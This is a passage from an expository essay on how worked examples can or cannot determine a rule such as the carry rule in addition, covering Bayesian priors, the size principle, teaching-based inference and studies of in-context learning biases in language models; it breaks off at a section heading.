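A finite set of examples can fix the rule if the rule must be a 200-cell table, in which each step depends only on a column's two digits and its incoming carry. Examples that show every cell then fix the rule for numbers of any length. The carry into the units column is always 0, and if the carry into a column is right, the table gives the right digit and the right carry into the next column, so every column is correct.

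Quus can't be written as a table like this, because a single column of digits doesn't show whether either number has reached 57. The quum of 60 and 10 is 5, so a units column of 0 and 0 would have to produce a 5. But the quum of 20 and 10 is 30, so the same column would also have to produce a 0.

Even so, Jones's past sums wouldn't quite settle 68 + 57. Numbers below 57 never have a tens digit above 5, so adding them can't produce a column with both an incoming carry and a digit of 6 or more. That leaves 64 cells of the table empty, including the one for the tens column of 68 + 57, which has a 6, a 5 and an incoming carry. Sums of numbers below 100 fill the whole table.

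A single sum of two 200-digit numbers would also be enough. Of the 100 cells without an incoming carry, 45 produce an outgoing carry, and of the 100 cells with an incoming carry, 45 don't. Because these counts match, all 200 cells can be arranged as consecutive columns in that sum.

The difficulty is the assumption about what each step may depend on. Each step a language model takes can normally depend on the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far, not just one column.

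### Sketchpad

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system that does impose this limit. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images, and shows it a picture of three cells at a time. For addition, the cells hold the carry and the two digits of one column. The model gives the total for that column, and ordinary software records it and moves to the next one. The model has no access to the rest of the sum or its own earlier steps.

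The carry cell is either blank or 1, and each digit cell is either blank or holds one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. In 200 of these, both digit cells are filled. The other 42 have at least one blank digit cell, for places where one or both numbers have run out of digits. Other operations, such as multiplication and subtraction, bring the total to 2,446 views. Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and then tested it on each one, and it passed every test.

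Mohsenvand proves that a system like this is correct at every length if and only if it is correct on every view that can come up. The column-by-column argument, extended to cover the other procedures, shows that correct views lead to correct sums. Conversely, a mistake on any such view makes some calculation wrong. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem. The proof assumes that the surrounding software lays out the problem properly and presents only views from the tables.

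Checking views is more reliable than checking whole sums. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views, leaving 40 unused. There are also exactly 40 views in which one number has run out of digits and the other hasn't, so each of the nine sums probably paired numbers of equal length. A fault in adding a short number to a long one could therefore have gone unnoticed.

Another theorem covers systems in which each step can also read the earlier steps, as happens with a scratchpad or a chain of thought. In that case, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness on longer inputs. The proof constructs a program whose only job is to repeat the same symbol after every input. One part of it gives the right symbol a score of R. Another part gives the wrong symbol a score that depends on the text so far:

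4Rk / (B + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after a fixed starting token, k is how many of them are inputs, and B is a constant. As the text grows, the inputs come to make up half of it, so this score climbs towards 2R. A large B delays the step at which the score passes R. With B = 2,005, the wrong symbol scores 0.9993R at step 1,000 and 1.0002R at step 1,002, where the program makes its first mistake. Testing the program on every run of up to 1,000 steps would therefore reveal no mistakes, and with a larger B, neither would a longer test.

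This program behaves like quus, with a cutoff just beyond the tests. Mohsenvand traces the idea to Edward Moore, who showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine that might have any number of internal states. The theorem shows that testing can't rule out such faults in real language models, but it doesn't show that they exist. Mohsenvand also proves that the guarantee holds again if earlier text can shift the scores by only a small enough amount. More test sums can't establish that limit, so it would have to be shown by analysing the network.

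Mohsenvand also tried few-shot demonstrations on the same model before its arithmetic training. With no examples, the model passed 12 of the 2,446 views, all of them additions that only required copying a digit. With eight solved views from the relevant table in the prompt, it passed 158 of the 2,380 views that weren't among the examples (6.6%). This result used the more generous scoring, which supplied the correct earlier parts of an answer before the model gave the next part. Without that help, it passed 35.

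Eight examples leave most of a table open, so the result may reflect the model's inability to tell which rule was intended. But the model was also very small, had to read the digits from tiny images, and was given prompts in an unfamiliar format, which could also explain the result. In the generous scoring, 45.8% of the individual outputs were right, but some outputs are the same in every row of a table, so the model could have copied them from the examples. A test with the same digits as plain text would help to separate ambiguity from trouble reading the images, but Mohsenvand doesn't report one.

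Examples can therefore fix a rule only from a limited set of candidates. Sketchpad limits the candidates by hiding everything except one column, and its training covers every case that remains. An ordinary few-shot prompt does neither, so the choice among the rules that fit depends on the model's existing biases.

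## How prior preferences choose among the rules that fit

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, describes how a learner should combine its existing biases with the examples it sees. The biases enter as a prior, a probability for each rule before the learner has seen any examples. The result is a posterior, the probability of each rule afterwards:

P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) / P(examples)

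Here P(rule) is the prior, and P(examples | rule) is the likelihood, the chance of getting these examples if that rule were the true one. P(examples) is the same for every rule and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

A worked sum consists of two numbers that somebody chose and the output that the rule gives for them, so the likelihood has two factors:

P(examples | rule) = P(inputs | rule) × P(outputs | inputs, rule)

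If the examples contain no mistakes, the second factor is 1 for every consistent rule and 0 for the rest. If whoever chose the numbers ignored the rule, perhaps by picking them at random, the first factor is the same for every rule and cancels out. All consistent rules then have the same likelihood, which leaves

posterior of a consistent rule = its prior ÷ the total prior of all consistent rules

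Under these conditions, examples can only eliminate rules. If one rule was ten times as probable as another before the examples and both fit them, it is still ten times as probable afterwards. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls this version "weak Bayes" and points out that the prior alone then determines how the learner generalises.

### A worked update

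Suppose a learner considers only four carry rules and starts by strongly favouring the correct one. The table shows its probabilities as examples arrive and, in brackets, those of a learner who starts with a flat prior.

| Rule | Prior | After 182 + 376 | After 14 + 28 | After a units column of 3 + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry at 10 or more (correct) | 0.90 (0.25) | 0.90 (0.25) | 0.957 (0.5) | 1 (1) |
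| Carry at 11 or more | 0.04 (0.25) | 0.04 (0.25) | 0.043 (0.5) | 0 (0) |
| Carry when the digit sum is odd | 0.03 (0.25) | 0.03 (0.25) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Carry in the second column only | 0.03 (0.25) | 0.03 (0.25) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

All four rules fit 182 + 376, so their probabilities don't change. As before, 14 + 28 eliminates the odd-sum and second-column rules. The remaining rules, thresholds 10 and 11, have a combined prior of 0.94, so the probability of the correct rule, threshold 10, rises to 0.90/0.94 = 0.957. The probability of threshold 11 also rises slightly, but only because two other rules were eliminated. The column 3 + 7 totals 10 and carries, which leaves only the correct rule, so the prior no longer matters.

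The prior matters a great deal before then. To find the probability of a carry in a new sum, a Bayesian learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that would produce one. Suppose it has seen only 182 + 376 and the next sum has 5 + 5 in the units. Only threshold 10 carries there, so the first learner gives a carry a probability of 0.90 and the flat learner gives it 0.25. The flat learner would leave the carry out, because the three wrong rules all give no carry and have a combined probability of 0.75.

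A flat prior isn't neutral, either, because the result depends on the list of rules. With a flat prior over every possible table of column totals, the probability of a carry on an unseen total stays at 50%, however many other totals the learner has seen, because half of the tables that fit the examples carry on it. With a flat prior over the 21 thresholds, seven fit the example 182 + 376, and four of those carry on a total of 12, so the probability of a carry there is 57%.

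### When a teacher chooses the examples

People who write demonstrations usually choose them with the rule in mind. The probability that they choose a particular example therefore depends on the rule, so their choice is evidence about which rule they meant.

The simplest case is the number game, a psychology task in which a computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 from a hidden concept. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, use the numbers 2, 16 and 4, which could be powers of two or just even numbers. There are 7 powers of two in the range and 50 even numbers. If the program picks at random from the concept, any particular power of two has a chance of 1/7 under the narrower concept and 1/50 under the broader one. In general, for a concept h with |h| members and n examples that all belong to it,

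P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

One example therefore favours powers of two by about 7 to 1, and three examples by about 364 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the concepts that fit, each additional example favours smaller ones more strongly over larger ones. He tested it by asking six people to guess a rectangular range of "healthy" insulin and cholesterol levels from a few dots. They extended their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread and less far when there were more dots, and weak Bayes predicts neither effect.

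The size principle doesn't apply to a random worked sum, because a carry rule gives an output for every column. It does apply if someone shows only columns that carry, drawn at random from all the columns that do. With no incoming carry, 45 of the 100 digit pairs carry under threshold 10 and 36 carry under threshold 11. Each example with a total of 11 or more then favours threshold 11 by 45/36, or 1.25 to 1. The learner with the 0.90 prior would switch to threshold 11 after 14 such examples. This is reasonable, since under threshold 10 a fifth of the examples should have totalled exactly 10, and none did.

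The size principle can also favour implausible rules. *How people learn from sparse data (from Tenenbaum et al., 2011)* describes a child who sees three horses and must work out what "horse" means. The likelihood counts against "all animals" but not against "all horses except Clydesdales", so the child needs a prior to reject the second meaning. Similarly, "carry at 10 or more, except for 6 + 7" covers one fewer digit pair than the correct rule, so carrying examples would slightly favour it until one included 6 + 7.

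A teacher can do better than pick at random from the cases that fit. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who chooses examples for their effect on the learner, and a learner who takes this into account (∝ means "proportional to"):

- P_teacher(examples | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | examples)^α
- P_learner(rule | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | rule) × P(rule)

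The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. Since each formula depends on the other, they start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the formulas in turn until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the teacher has one of the four carry rules in mind and can show either 182 + 376 or 23 + 17, whose units digits sum to 10. The answer to 23 + 17 is 40 under threshold 10, 30 under threshold 11, and 130 under both the odd-sum and second-column rules. A learner with a flat prior could therefore identify either threshold with certainty from 23 + 17, but an answer of 130 would leave the other two rules at 0.5 each. A teacher with a threshold in mind would therefore show 182 + 376 only 20% of the time, compared with 33% for a teacher with one of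 the other rules in mind. A learner who sees 182 + 376 should lower the probability of threshold 10 from 0.25 to about 0.19.

If the teacher and learner both know that the prior for ordinary carrying is 0.90, the effect reverses. A teacher of ordinary addition can show 182 + 376 fairly safely, and does so 47% of the time. A teacher of any other rule would show it less than 6% of the time, because the learner would almost certainly misunderstand. Seeing it now raises the probability of ordinary carrying (threshold 10) from 0.90 to 0.989 after one round of this reasoning, and further rounds raise it more. So an easy example can be good evidence for the ordinary rule if the teacher is trying to help and knows what the learner assumes.

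People do seem to reason this way. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. The students mostly put the inside points in the corners and the outside points just beyond the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. In contrast, volunteers in a study by Khan and colleagues taught a robot with extreme cases. One likely reason is that everyone in the rectangle game knows only position matters, so there are no wrong features to rule out.

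It is less clear that a language model makes this inference from a user's examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game to five models and found no strong size effect when they only asked whether another number belonged. The effect appeared in most of the models when the prompt listed each number's properties, and GPT-4o then closely matched human behaviour. A teacher also has to guess the learner's prior, and a model's prior may not be much like a person's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with human participants in 258 experiments, mostly on common-sense reasoning. In the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

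### Where a prior for the right rule could come from

One possible source of prior preferences is simplicity. A common way to measure it is description length, the number of bits L in the shortest statement of a rule in a fixed language. Each rule then gets a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior. The ratio of 0.90 to 0.04 in the worked update corresponds to a difference of about 4.5 bits.

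Which rule is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. In binary, "odd" is about as simple as a rule can be, because it depends only on the last digit. "At least ten" takes longer to describe. Column totals go up to 19, which takes five binary digits, worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A total is ten or more if the 16s digit is 1, or if the 8s digit is 1 and so is at least one of the 4s and 2s digits. In decimal, "at least ten" is the shorter rule, because it just means that the total has two digits, whereas "odd" means that the last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

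Mathematicians have shown that a rule's shortest description in one general-purpose language can be longer than in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the translator could easily be longer than any of these carry rules. Simplicity also does little to separate threshold 10 from threshold 11, since in most languages the two descriptions would differ only in the number.

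Bayes' rule gives simpler families of rules an advantage without anyone counting bits. Suppose a learner is evenly split between "some threshold" and "any table of column totals", with a flat prior inside each family. A third of the thresholds fit 182 + 376, but only an eighth of the tables do, so the probability of the threshold family rises from 50% to 73%. After 14 + 28, it rises to 86%. A flexible family can fit almost anything, so it gives a low probability to any particular set of examples. Statisticians call this the Bayesian Occam's razor.

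*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) finds something similar in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers trained on tasks of several levels of complexity used the simplest kind of rule that fit the examples in the prompt, even though a more complex kind also fit. However, the training deliberately included both simple and complex tasks, so the result doesn't show which carry rules would count as simple for a commercial model.

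Training text is a more obvious source of these preferences. Ordinary addition appears in schoolbooks, receipts and web pages, and hardly anybody writes about carrying at 11. A network trained to predict such text should therefore favour ordinary addition whenever a plus sign appears. Frequency thus favours carrying at 10 over carrying at 11, while simplicity barely distinguishes them.

Developers also train chat models on instructions paired with good responses, which probably strengthens the expectation that a user wants something conventional. This training also makes an instruction in the prompt more useful as evidence. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats an instruction as correct for a task if people with that task in mind are more likely to give it than people with any other task in mind. If "please add these numbers" were 20 times as likely from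 someone who wanted ordinary addition as from someone who wanted any of the other three rules, the instruction would raise the probability of ordinary addition from 0.25, under a flat prior, to 0.87.

Tong and colleagues prove that the influence of the instruction generally shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. In the noise-free case above, though, only examples on which the rules disagree can reduce it. They give the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", where the task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. Adding "UK → London" would leave the instruction just as important, but "Australia → Sydney" would show without it that the task is to name the largest city.

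### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

None of this requires a language model to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that something like it could arise from ordinary pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. A document usually sticks to one topic and format, which they call its concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt also has a shared concept, namely the task, and the same ability can pick it up. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". In symbols, for a list of separate concepts,

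P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts, averaging over rules as in the 5 + 5 example. The prior for each concept is how often it occurs in pretraining.

Prompts differ somewhat from ordinary documents, since a biography wouldn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the method can still work in a simplified world where a random process with hidden states generates each document. Like Gold's guarantee, their theorem assumes an endless supply of examples. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy if the true concept is "distinguishable" from every other, meaning that the average evidence one example provides for the true concept over a rival outweighs the confusion caused by the unnatural joins between examples. For thresholds 10 and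 11, only columns that total exactly 10 provide such evidence.

They then trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. But in-context learning failed when pretraining contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from pretraining. If the same were true of large models, no number of demonstrations could teach a carry rule that was missing from the training text.

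In more recent accounts, a trained network isn't always confined to the tasks it met in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the behaviour of such networks as a weighted average of two strategies, one suited to the tasks seen in training and another that generalises to new tasks of the same kind. Pretraining shifts the balance between them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large language models. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), uncertainty about which task the prompt demonstrates limits performance, and pretraining alone can't remove that limit. The flat learner in the worked update faces this uncertainty after 14 + 28, when two rules have a probability of 0.5 each and it can't tell whether 10 carries.

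One objection to the whole account is that the order of the examples doesn't change the posterior under Bayes' rule, but it does change language models' predictions. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, but they find that the departure from it can be small. After 256 random 0s and 1s, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were on average only 0.020 bits worse than those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, where a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit. They were also closer to the Bayesian predictor's than to those of a predictor that copied the frequencies seen so far, especially after only a few examples, when a prior matters most.

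Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared several versions of a Bayesian model with answers from people and from o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The version that fitted o1-mini best, and people worst, had no prior and picked the concept with the highest likelihood. By the size principle, after a single example that concept is the set containing only that number, and o1-mini mostly did not generalise from one example. Both results could be right, since good Bayesian prediction on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. Chlon and colleagues read probabilities directly from the network as it predicted random symbols, while Bazigaran and Sohn asked a different model yes-or-no questions about meaningful concepts.

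*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but notes that Xie and colleagues did not prove that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language work this way. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four models on nine tasks and found that accuracy dropped when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter attributes this to the models relying too much on statistical patterns in the prompt, though mistakes in execution could also account for some of the drop.

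### When ordinary addition is the wrong default

A prior that favours ordinary addition helps only if the user wants ordinary addition. Suppose someone is working in base 8, where carrying starts at 8, and gives the examples 21 + 34 = 55 and 12 + 43 = 55. Neither needs a carry, so both also fit ordinary addition. Asked for 45 + 27, a model with the usual prior would answer 72, but the answer in base 8 is 74. The model would be just as confident in 72 as it would be if the user wanted ordinary addition.

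With noise-free examples, a single disambiguating example would fix this. But a learner that allows for mistakes can treat an example that contradicts its favored rule as a typing error. For instance, thresholds 10 and 11 might have the earlier priors of 0.90 and 0.04, with the learner assuming that 5% of the carries in its examples are wrong. If someone who wants threshold 11 shows it 3 + 7 with no carry, the learner still gives ordinary addition (threshold 10) a probability of 54% when comparing just these two rules. A second such column lowers that to 6%. If the prior odds were a million to one in favor of ordinary addition, which may be closer to the balance in ordinary text, threshold 11 would need five such columns to come out ahead.

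## Which rules language models prefer when examples are ambiguous

Researchers can't read a language model's prior directly, so they infer it from the model's answers. To compare any two rules, they usually show the model examples that fit both, then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. The examples don't favour either rule, so if the model's answers consistently follow one, the preference comes from the model.

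### The disambiguation test

For example, the correct carry rule and the odd-sum rule described earlier both fit 182 + 376. In columns with no incoming carry, they disagree on 55 of the 100 possible digit pairs. In 25 of these, such as 5 + 5, the sum is even and at least 10, so only the correct rule produces a carry. The other 30, such as 4 + 3, have odd sums below 10, so only the odd-sum rule does. A tester could show a model the worked sum and then count how often it follows each rule in columns where the two disagree.

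Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, turn this count into a score called h-accuracy, where h is the rule in question. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, then

h-accuracy = (number of test inputs where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test inputs)

If there are two possible outputs and the two rules disagree on every test input, each answer matches exactly one rule, so the two h-accuracies add up to 100%. The test also needs equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, which would mean 25 of each in the carry example. Otherwise, a model that carried in every column would seem to prefer the odd-sum rule, because that rule carries in 30 of the 55 cases.

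A score near 50% could mean that the model has no preference, is guessing because it can't do the task, or is following a third rule. For example, on the balanced carry test, a model that carried whenever the top digit was larger would score about 45% for the correct rule and 55% for the odd-sum rule, although it was using neither.

### Sentiment against punctuation

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3. The davinci model was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. Both are long out of date, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

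Each prompt contained 16 texts, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. In one version, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

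Both models strongly preferred sentiment to superficial features. When the final punctuation mark fitted the labels equally well, davinci went by sentiment 98.3% of the time and text-davinci-002 99.1%. The figures were almost the same when the competing feature was the length of the review. When it was the subject of the review, davinci went by sentiment only 56.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for text-davinci-002.

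The two models differed more on pairs of sentences. In one task, the labels fitted both the standard question, whether the first sentence implied the second, and a simpler rule, whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. Davinci followed the word-overlap rule 69.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 39.2%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, davinci gave the answer to the question 38.2% of the time and otherwise followed a superficial feature, while text-davinci-002 gave the answer 73.4% of the time. Training on instructions may have made text-davinci-002 more likely to follow the conventional task, as expected from the previous section. But the two models also had different pretraining data, so this comparison can't show whether instruction training caused the difference.

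### Trying to change the preference

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less conventional feature in four ways:

- replacing half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones
- using meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0
- adding an instruction that named the intended feature
- adding a one-sentence explanation to each example

Averaged over all the alternative features, text-davinci-002 had a baseline score of 30.5%. Explanations raised this by 33.8 percentage points, labels by 24.4, instructions by 24.2 and disambiguating examples by 21.1. For davinci, which had a baseline of 46.9%, disambiguating examples raised the score most, by 18.6 points, while instructions lowered it by 2.4 points.

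The averages hide very large differences between features. This table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed each alternative feature instead of sentiment:

| Intended feature | No help | Disambiguating examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length of review | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
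| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Almost any hint switched the model to the subject of the review, but eight examples that contradicted the sentiment rule barely moved it towards punctuation. This is far from Bayesian updating. If a learner assumed that 5% of the labels were wrong, each contradicting example would favour punctuation by 19 to 1, and all eight together by about 17 billion to 1.

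One possible reason is that the model had trouble using the punctuation mark at all. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that word overlap is harder for models to recognise. The results with explanations fit this idea, since the model did no better than chance even when each example spelled out its reason ("The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1"). If so, the low score reflects both a failure to execute the intended rule and a preference for another one, and h-accuracy can't separate the two.

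The form of a hint could matter more than its level of detail. In the questions about passages, one alternative feature was whether the question began with a form of "be" or "do". Labelling the examples "be" or "do", after the words "Question word?", made text-davinci-002 follow this feature 99.9% of the time. When given a full instruction describing the feature instead, the model followed it only 16.5% of the time, slightly less than the 20.3% with no hint.

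### People, models and an ideal learner

A model can have no strong preference between two features and still be slow to notice when an example shows which one determines the label. Tamkin and colleagues measured this with AmbiBench, a set of six simple tasks in which each sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The learner labeled 20 sentences in a row with X or Y and saw the correct label after each one.

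Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses at random until the examples identify the feature and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently and each is present half the time, the oracle doesn't need many examples, because the chance that n examples still fit both features is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6% after five.

Neither the models nor the human participants came close to the oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who performed about as well as a much smaller version of GPT-3. This isn't strong evidence of superhuman learning, because the participants were online workers who may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. When the instructions named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Only the two largest models trained on human feedback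 came close to that accuracy. Davinci did poorly despite its size, and so did the smaller models with feedback training, so high accuracy apparently required both size and feedback training.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous examples, and that the models had learned from them to look for whatever resolved the ambiguity. To check this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and was ahead of it over the first eight examples. A control model trained on the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying in each prompt, didn't improve.

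The control makes it unlikely that davinci had only adapted to the format. The features in the test never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model can't have learned to prefer them either. It seems to have learned to use disambiguating examples when given them, which would help more with carry rules than a fixed preference for one kind of feature.

### Whether a model's stated rule matches its answers

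In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can be trusted to report which rule it has inferred, using number sequences with more than one possible continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 fits the rule 4x + 3, which continues with 19. It also fits a rule that multiplies x by 3 and then sets the last two binary digits of the result to 1. That rule turns 6, 9 and 12 into 7, 11 and 15, but it leaves the next multiple, 15, unchanged, so the sequence continues with a second 15.

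The researchers asked each model for the next number in the sequence and, in a separate prompt, for the rule. Both prompts included the full list of possible rules and eight solved examples. An answer counted as consistent if the stated rule produced both the original sequence and the model's next number.

| Model | Consistent answers | Expected if the model chose separately at random |
|---|---|---|
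| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

So the models mostly chose the same rule in both prompts, even though neither prompt included their answer to the other. Telling them to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference. The models were much worse at judging their own consistency than at being consistent. The two weaker ones tended to call their answers consistent when they weren't, while GPT-4 underestimated how often its answers matched.

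A model can settle on one answer and still assign probability to other valid ones. Bartsch and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 usually gave the other valid continuations higher probabilities than any invalid one, roughly as a Bayesian learner would. When the model had to choose among written rules instead of numbers, however, it ranked the valid alternatives above all the invalid ones at most 30% of the time.

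Asking the models of 2023 about the rule was informative but not reliable enough to replace a test. Even GPT-4's stated rule did not match its continuation in almost a fifth of cases. The model may have used a different rule in each prompt or miscalculated the next number.

### Examples that identify the task

More recent models still depend heavily on whether the examples settle the question. Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on naming a sport associated with a country and a person associated with a company. Some prompts contained identifying examples, such as a sport distinctive enough of its country to point to one rule. Others contained ambiguous examples, where the answer was connected to the country or company in a way that fitted several rules. With eight examples in the prompt, the models got these proportions right:

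| Task | Model | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Qwen-30B-A3B | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| Sport | Qwen-235B-A22B | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| Person | Qwen-30B-A3B | 82.0% | 99.0% |
| Person | Qwen-235B-A22B | 64.8% | 84.5% |

The gap between the two kinds of example generally widened as the number of examples increased from two to eight. A larger model didn't remove the problem, and with ambiguous examples the 235-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one at naming people.

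These scores count only the intended rule as correct, so a model that adopted another reasonable rule would get no credit. They measure how much the ambiguous examples reduce accuracy for a user who had one rule in mind, but not which rule the models inferred instead. A disambiguation test would also need an answer key for each rival rule.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined the internal calculations of language models to see how much weight they give different examples. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. A small group of these heads produces a function vector, a set of numbers that represents the task in the prompt. When researchers add this vector to the model's calculations on a prompt with no examples, the model can often do the task.

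Wang and colleagues found that the function vector for a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from its individual examples. They then built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for example, "put → put" also fits the rule "copy the word", but "walk → walked" does not.

In one past-tense test of gemma-2-2b, a small model, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. With equal attention, these three would get 30% of the total. They got 32% when the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information, and 61% when the model could relate each example to the earlier ones. The model could pick out the informative examples much better once it could compare them.

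This selection also affected performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues transferred only the improved attention pattern into the restricted version of the model, the function vector usually reproduced the task better. Transferring the information the heads carried had less consistent effects.

A similar mechanism could help a model give more weight to a boundary column in a worked sum than to the easy columns. But the tasks here were short, one-step mappings, and an example that gets extra attention may still not overcome a strong preference, such as the one for sentiment over punctuation.

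### Whether models choose the simplest rule

One possible source of a prior is a preference for simple rules. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested large language models for this preference. They gave each model a short description of an invented world and some observations to explain. A real-world version might state that Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and are all cute. The simplest explanation is "all cats are cute". The model could instead list the three observations as separate facts, which would explain them equally well but give no basis for predicting whether another cat is cute.

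Sun and Saparov scored the answers for weak accuracy, which required the hypotheses to explain every observation, and strong accuracy, which required them to match the simplest set exactly. They also measured quality by taking the average number of observations that each of a model's hypotheses helped to explain and dividing it by the same average for the intended hypotheses. In one example, three intended hypotheses each helped to explain three observations. A model's five hypotheses covered the same observations with an average of 2, so their quality was 2/3.

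All seven models scored above 80% both at explaining the observations and at matching the simplest explanation when the world had one level of categories and only one hypothesis was missing. Scores fell in worlds with more levels. With several hypotheses missing, most models dropped from above 80% to below 50% when a second level was added, even though the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. In shallow worlds, even the strongest models, o3 and GPT-5.4, explained the observations almost perfectly but matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

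A common error was to repeat an observation as a hypothesis. With worked additions, this would be like answering "8 and 7 carry" when asked for the carry rule. That answer fits the worked sum but fills in only one of the 200 cells in the carry table. Models may not prefer simple rules, at least when they have to write them out. Someone can add correctly without being able to state the general rule, so these results don't show that models would generalise from a worked sum one cell at a time.

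### When the examples are sufficient

A model might also miss the rule for reasons other than ambiguity. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removed the ambiguity by giving models enough examples to determine the rule. The tasks use rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "change b to a when it comes right after ba", which turns bab into baa. In each task, a letter's new form depends only on a few neighbouring letters. As with the carry table, this restriction lets a finite set of examples determine the rule. The prompt stated the restriction, and known algorithms can recover the rule efficiently.

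In one of the harder settings, the alphabet had four letters, each rule could depend on up to four letters at a time, and the model had to find three rules. If the rules depend on the original letters, examples covering all 340 strings of one to four letters are enough. Hua and colleagues gave the model twice as many examples as necessary and checked whether its rules reproduced them all.

Five of the six models never managed this. The sixth, o3-mini, succeeded on one problem out of ten in each of two families of rules and three out of ten in the third. But it found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, depending on the family. Giving models more examples than they needed tended to lower their scores, although extra correct examples can only help an ideal learner.

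These failures are weak evidence about the models' preferences, because the rules they proposed contradicted the examples. The models had trouble searching for a consistent rule or checking whether they had found one. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What a carry-rule test would need

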